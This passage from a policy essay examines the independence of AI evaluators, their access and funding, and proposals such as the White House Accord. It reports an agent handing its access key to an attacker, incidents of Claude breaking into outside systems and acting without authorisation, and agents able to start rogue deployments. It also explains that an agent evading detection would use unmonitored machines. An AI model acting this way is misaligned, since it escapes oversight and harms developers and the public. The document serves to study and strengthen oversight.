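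The same people also move between evaluators, funders and companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, later ran the AI programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, and now runs the evaluation group Guidelight. Rajiv Dattani sits on the board of METR and was a founding adviser to Transluce, both of which are among OpenAI's four assessors. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once worked at OpenAI, as did Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre where METR began and is now a director of OpenAI's nonprofit.

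Many of these people met through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that took an early interest in AI risk. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics attacked some evaluators for their close ties to the movement as policymakers looked for inspectors they could trust.

Some of this overlap is justified. Few people know how to look for deception in a frontier model, and many of them learned at a frontier developer. Former employees may also know which records to ask for. If evaluators refused to hire anyone who had worked at an AI company, they would lose much of the expertise that makes inside access useful.

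A future job is probably a bigger risk to an evaluator's independence than a past one, because the evaluator may want to please the next employer. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, has written a standard for independence called AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.

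Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps with an invented brother and sister who start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his sister his shares and leaves to found an evaluator, which their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a job there at four times his salary, with equity to replace the shares he gave her. The story is deliberately absurd, but a company could easily offer an ordinary evaluator a job halfway through a review.

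People who move from watchdogs to AI developers don't always become compliant. Of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, Mikita Balesni had worked at Apollo Research and Korbak at Britain's AI Security Institute. If their account is right, they lost their jobs because they kept working like evaluators at OpenAI.

### Signs of capture

Nobody can observe directly whether an evaluator has started to think like the company it watches. But the cases above suggest some things that outsiders can check:

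| Question | Diamonds, forests and oil | AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Does the monitor publish adverse findings? | Global Witness did so while it was Cambodia's official monitor | METR has, mostly about the quality of companies' evidence |
| Does it keep its access afterwards? | Cambodia removed Global Witness | METR has kept and extended its access at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Does the public find out if the party under scrutiny pulls out? | Yes, when the United States left the EITI | Not necessarily, under the terms of METR's May report |
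| Can a critic leave and explain why? | Global Witness and IMPACT did | Access Now did, but no embedded evaluator is known to have tried |
| Who chooses a replacement? | In Cambodia, the government had the last word | The company |

None of these signs is conclusive by itself. A monitor that publishes nothing critical may be watching a careful company, and a captured monitor could publish frequent minor criticisms to look independent. If a monitor's private conclusions were regularly harsher than its public ones, that would be stronger evidence of capture. An evaluator's former staff could say whether this had happened, if their contracts allowed it.

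METR does well on the first two questions. The others remain open because embedded evaluation at Anthropic and OpenAI is only weeks old. No embedded evaluator is publicly known to have told either company just before a launch that a model was too dangerous to release, or to have disputed a redaction in public and lost.

Resigning in protest would also be harder for an embedded evaluator than it was for Global Witness, which could explain why it left the Kimberley Process by pointing to killings that newspapers had already reported. METR did its March review under a nondisclosure agreement. An evaluator that quit over something in a company's private records might be allowed to announce its departure but not what it had found, and the company could then tell the public that the two sides had simply disagreed.

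## What independent organisations would need

Companies have so far set most of the terms on which embedded evaluators work. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei promised to admit them to Anthropic, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. A developer may not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.
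2. Each developer embeds several organisations with different viewpoints and expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can redact only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.
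4. The company does not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions, for instance by suing them, and their funding doesn't depend on its goodwill.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff. The exceptions are for sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

Some signatories run organisations that would get the work, so they have an interest in favourable terms. But the list also includes people who usually focus on different AI risks, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns about loss of control, and Joy Buolamwini, whose Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against biased AI.

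Accenture, which Anthropic already uses as an evaluator, would probably fail the first condition because it is also a commercial partner of the company.

The forum's AEF-1 standard sets out terms of this kind for evaluators and developers to adopt. The signatories cite Transluce, SecureBio and METR as early users, and say METR used it for its Frontier Risk Report in May. A shared standard helps a small evaluator refuse a bad clause, because the evaluator can point out that others refuse it too. But adopting AEF-1 doesn't guarantee everything in the letter, since the companies in METR's May report could still withdraw silently. Bak-Coleman's complaint that AEF-1's employment check misses pending job offers also remains unresolved.

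The five conditions mostly concern what a company owes its evaluators. Evaluators also need enough skilled people and good security of their own, and someone with authority has to act on what they find.

### What the company has to grant

If evaluators have access comparable to that of senior staff, a company cannot steer an investigation by choosing what to show them. They also do not have to request each further record, which would reveal their suspicions to the company.

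The exception for customers' data is reasonable, but it could hide much of the evidence that people are misusing a model, because that evidence is mostly in their conversations with it. An evaluator who studies misuse would need at least some of those conversations, with the names removed.

Freedom to publish prevents a different failure, in which an evaluator finds a problem and only the company hears about it. The time limit on redactions may be the most useful part of the third condition. If the measurements that Anthropic removed from METR's November report became public after eighteen months, the training methods behind them would be old, and anyone could check whether METR had interpreted the evidence correctly. Knowing this would give METR an extra reason to be careful now.

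When evidence has to stay secret, the evaluator can at least tell readers what it could not see. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and made the right to it an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Reporting directly to the board also helps, because it stops a manager from withholding bad news.

Evaluators can use these rights only if the company can't punish them for it. In *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), David Duvenaud, who once led a team at Anthropic that tested models' alignment, said that evaluators have to be "protected from retaliation" and must not be "politically captured". A ban on retaliatory lawsuits would help, but a company could more easily let an evaluator's contract run out, and it would be hard to prove that it did so as punishment. A fixed term of several years would make this kind of retaliation harder,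 especially if somebody other than the company chose the replacement. Cambodia's government kept that choice for itself when it removed Global Witness.

### What evaluators have to build

An evaluator needs enough money in reserve to keep paying its staff while it replaces a client or donor lost after a harsh report. METR's recent fundraising gives it such a reserve. An evaluator that relies on fees from developers is more exposed, because losing a client would mean losing both access and income.

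A single evaluator, however well funded, can share a blind spot with the company or make a mistake. If two teams study the same question, readers can see whether they agree. This works only if the teams differ enough that they are unlikely to miss the same things. Two groups of former OpenAI researchers with the same donors might well overlook the same problem, while a specialist in medical privacy might raise a question that neither had considered.

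Skilled people are the hardest of these to obtain. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, concludes that California needs to strengthen its whole system for evaluating AI. The report's contributors are a small example of the shortage. Since finishing it, one has joined Anthropic, one OpenAI, two Coefficient Giving, and one the California office that receives reports of safety incidents. Companies, funders and the state are hiring from the same small group, so evaluators may have good access but lack staff who can use it.

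#### Keeping intruders out and models in

An evaluator with access to several developers is an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) gave an unusually frank account of how close it came to a serious loss.

In March a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the software silently switched off the login page, which left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for its access key, which the agent gave. Over the next three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model time with the key.

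METR was slow to notice because its own experiments often use models heavily. The developer had also given METR free credits, so no bill arrived, and the key had no spending limit. The damage went no further because METR divides company data into four levels of sensitivity and restricts access to the top two. The researcher had no access to either, so the key worked only for public models.

The May attack exposed a weakness in those barriers. METR had accidentally left a query tool open on a public website, and a bug in it could have let a stranger read unpublished test results. The database was meant to hold only material from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some sensitive outputs by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had probed the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or read anything private.

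METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public websites from its internal systems and added alerts for unusual spending. An organisation needs these basic measures before it receives details of several developers' training methods.

Evaluators also need to contain the models they test. They often test a model with its safeguards switched off to find out the worst it could do. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the first three incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems resulted from a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test. METR says an initial scan of its own evaluations found no evidence of similar incidents. Because outside tests can endanger the public, developers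 have a fair reason to ask how evaluators run them.

### Testing a safety claim

Cotra objected that companies had not made claims precise enough for anyone to verify. Apollo Research has proposed a way to organise an evaluation around such claims:

1. The developer states a safety claim.
2. The evaluator tries to verify or falsify it, using evidence from inside the company.
3. The evaluator publishes the result.

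A company that chose its own claims would choose easy ones. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) therefore sets out four claims that Apollo thinks every developer must be able to make to continue safely. Apollo is now examining these claims at OpenAI. A developer that can't support one of them has a problem even if it never promised anything on the subject. This improves on comparing a system card with a safety framework, because a company can pass that comparison by promising little.

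monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, apply the method to monitors, the AI systems that watch a developer's own agents for misbehaviour. Their first three claims are that monitors cover every internal use of the developer's models, that they would detect a rogue deployment, and that people have good reason to trust them. A rogue deployment is a group of agents running without human knowledge. The danger is more than theoretical. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small one.

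#### A worked example

Suppose a developer claims that its monitors cover all internal use. The evaluator first decides what would refute this, in this case any session that no monitor checked, and then compares the company's server records with its monitoring records for the same month. The servers ran 200,000 agent sessions, and the monitors checked 196,000 of them. The claim is false because the monitors missed 4,000 sessions (2%), all from one research team's machines.

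Next, the evaluator tests whether the monitors would catch a rogue agent by staging 50 harmless imitations of sabotage in monitored sessions. The monitors flag 45, a detection rate of 90%, though with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be between about 78% and 97%.

Suppose a company monitors 98% of its machines and detects 90% of attempted misbehaviour on them. An agent trying to avoid detection would use the unmonitored machines, where its chance of being caught is zero. The 2% gap is therefore much more serious than the 10% failure rate. A published result should explain why, because readers might otherwise multiply the two figures and conclude that the company would notice about 88% of attempts, which would be right only if agents misbehaved at random.

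The third claim, about trust, needs a different test. Developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so a monitor may share a fault with the agent it watches. The evaluator could check whether the monitor is more lenient towards copies of itself than towards other models.

The company could reasonably redact the name of the team that ran the unmonitored machines, at least until it had fixed the problem, but it should not be able to redact the 2% figure. If it fixes the problem, the evaluator can repeat the comparison the following month and publish that result too.

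Some claims will remain hard to settle. One of Apollo's four claims is that models never attempted subversion during internal use. An evaluator can't prove this and can only report that the monitors found no attempt, which is weak evidence if they miss one attempt in ten and don't cover every machine. The method also gives the evaluator no power to make a company close a gap that the evaluation reveals.

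### How the current arrangements compare

The table applies all eight requirements to the access Anthropic announced for METR in October and to the agreements OpenAI signed in November.

| Requirement | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access comparable to senior staff | Partly met: "employee-like" access, still largely untried | Not met: selected areas only, with limits on talking to staff |
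| Freedom to publish | Partly met: no veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions | Partly met: OpenAI can't redact a finding for being unfavourable, but can delay reports and remove confidential evidence |
| Secure funding | Partly met: no company money, but free use of models | Partly met: METR relies on donations, while Apollo usually charges developers |
| Protection from retaliation | Not met: Anthropic can end the arrangement | Not met: OpenAI decides whether to renew, and it dismissed METR's contact |
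| Several evaluators with different views | Partly met: others take part but see less | Partly met: four organisations, mostly working on different questions |
| Enough skilled people | Partly met: six staff in a company of thousands | Partly met: Apollo has six people for four months |
| Good security | Partly met: METR reports no sensitive loss, but two near-misses | Partly met, on METR's record |
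| An authority that must act | Not met: Anthropic decides what to do | Not met: OpenAI decides what to do |

Neither company can meet the last requirement alone, because a company can abolish an authority it sets up for itself.

Independent organisations would need skilled people. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. That is 27.5 person-weeks, or a little over half a year's work for one person. If Anthropic had 5,000 employees, its staff would have worked 55,000 person-weeks in the same period, 2,000 times as much.

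An evaluator doesn't need as many staff as the company it evaluates, just as an accountant doesn't need to repeat every sale to check the books. METR focused on one main question, how much AI was speeding up research, and got a useful answer. But a small team has to choose its questions carefully and has little time to look for problems that nobody has thought to ask about.

The newer arrangements involve more staff time. Six METR staff working full time at Anthropic for a year would put in about 276 person-weeks, allowing for holidays, ten times as much as the November assessment. Apollo's team at OpenAI will put in roughly 100 person-weeks over its four months.

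### Who could make a company act

An authority that must act could still reject some findings. It could be required to reply publicly within, say, 30 days, and either order a change or explain why the company doesn't need to make one. None of the current proposals goes quite that far.

#### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's name for AI, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator checks whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the board makes sure that problems get fixed.

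In December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the second date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The order is odd because the auditor could start work a month before the company has settled the standards to audit. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

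The accord would extend outside auditing to companies that have done less of it, and it gives auditors a board committee to report to. But the company chooses the auditor, and the four layers include no right to publish and no protection for an auditor who causes the company trouble. The accord also creates no outside authority, because the committee is part of the company. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. He also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That board might eventually provide outside authority if it gets the power to give orders.

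OpenAI has said its November agreements fulfil its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, which shows that the accord requires much less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

#### An industry standards body

In September 2026 The Straits Times reported, in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, that the three companies were developing an idea from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In July, Hassabis had called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful models before release. The idea is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers in the United States.

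Such a body would help most with staffing and funding, because it could pay for experts and for the computing power that large-scale tests require. But FINRA's power comes from the law. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, it can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. An AI body that companies could leave at will would be much weaker.

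A standards body would also have trouble including different views. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" and asked "who gets to participate". A standards body could address this by giving seats to smaller developers, independent researchers and the public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the commercial race that Amodei wants to slow down.

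#### Amodei's outline for a law

In November, Amodei set out five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace across the frontier. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

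This proposal would do the most to give findings consequences, because an evaluator who found a serious fault could take it to an official with the power to stop the training run. It would also require companies to accept embedded evaluation, so they couldn't end it after a bad report. Congress would still have to decide who pays the evaluators, who chooses them, what they may publish and how the law protects them. Depending on those decisions, even well-funded evaluators could lack independence.

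The larger difficulty is that the framework isn't law. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. The company has begun to follow parts of the framework voluntarily and is free to stop.

#### State and European law

New York and Illinois have adopted frameworks similar to SB 53. Ziosi describes the approach as "trust but verify", because companies design their own safeguards and government bodies can check what they say about them. SB 53 doesn't require developers to admit embedded evaluators, so it does little for access, publication or funding. It does provide an authority, the attorney general, who can decide whether to act on a complaint but doesn't have to explain the decision to the group that made it.

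The European Union has stronger powers on paper. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, appoint independent experts to evaluate them, restrict or withdraw a model from the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. An expert appointed by the Commission wouldn't need the developer's invitation to evaluate a model. But the Commission doesn't have to use these powers when a watchdog finds a problem, or publish everything its experts find. It is also less clear how far the law applies to models that a company uses only internally in California, and Apollo thinks some of the worst risks arise from internal use.

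Combining these proposals would cover more than any one of them alone. A law like the one Amodei proposes could require embedded evaluation, an independent fund could pay for it, and the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions could govern access and publication. Congress has shown little sign of passing such a law.

### Cost, secrecy and speed

Developers can fairly object that evaluators take up engineers' time. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes how its member companies already assess models in two stages, first for dangerous capabilities and then for whether the safeguards work, so a company may see a third check as duplication.

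The cost is small for the largest companies. At a generous $500,000 a year per person, the staff time for METR's November assessment would have cost about $300,000, and Anthropic took in that much every four minutes in the first nine months of 2026. The burden would be much heavier for a start-up. Lawmakers could exempt companies below a certain revenue, as SB 53 does for its main duties, but that would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. It would be better to base the duty on what the model can do and have a public fund pay for evaluations that small developers can't afford.

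The need for secrecy is a stronger objection, and METR's incidents support it. Having evaluators work on the company's machines lowers the risk of theft, but some information, such as how to make a weapon, should never become public. In those cases, a second evaluator can check the first one's work so the public doesn't have to rely on one organisation's word.

The objection about speed is that a company that waits for its evaluators may lose ground to one that doesn't. Embedded evaluators should reduce the delay, because they can test claims while the model is still in development. In the worked example, an evaluator could compare the monitoring records every week, long before anyone set a release date. A long delay would then usually mean that a claim had failed, in which case the company ought to slow down. Some waiting is hard to avoid for larger questions. METR's assessment took 78 days,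 so Amodei's proposed pause would be just about long enough for a similar one.

### What outside groups still need

Most watchdogs will never have staff embedded at a developer, and some, like the Midas Project, do work that doesn't require it. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter says embedded evaluation should complement greater public transparency and wider access for independent researchers.

Outside groups need to be told about incidents because they can't learn of most of them any other way. Duvenaud told Vennavally-Rao that OpenAI "did not actually disclose" all the times it had lost control of its models. Under SB 53, reports of critical incidents go to a state office. Publishing a version of each report with dangerous details removed would let campaigners compare companies. Campaigners would also benefit if developers published their safety claims in the same format every time and marked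 any change of wording. The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex might have been much shorter if OpenAI had done this.

They also need protection. Researchers who probe released models need a promise that they won't lose their accounts for it, and small groups need access to lawyers and insurance before a company subpoenas them. A shared legal defence fund would cost donors little compared with what they already spend on AI safety.

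Embedded evaluators could help outside groups directly by taking their questions. The Midas Project had only documents to support its claim that OpenAI had released a model without the necessary safeguards, while someone inside the company might have established the facts in an afternoon. A union of data workers in Nairobi could also submit questions, as could parents who want to know what a chatbot does with their children's conversations. Evaluators couldn't investigate every question, but they could publish the ones they received and say which they had declined.
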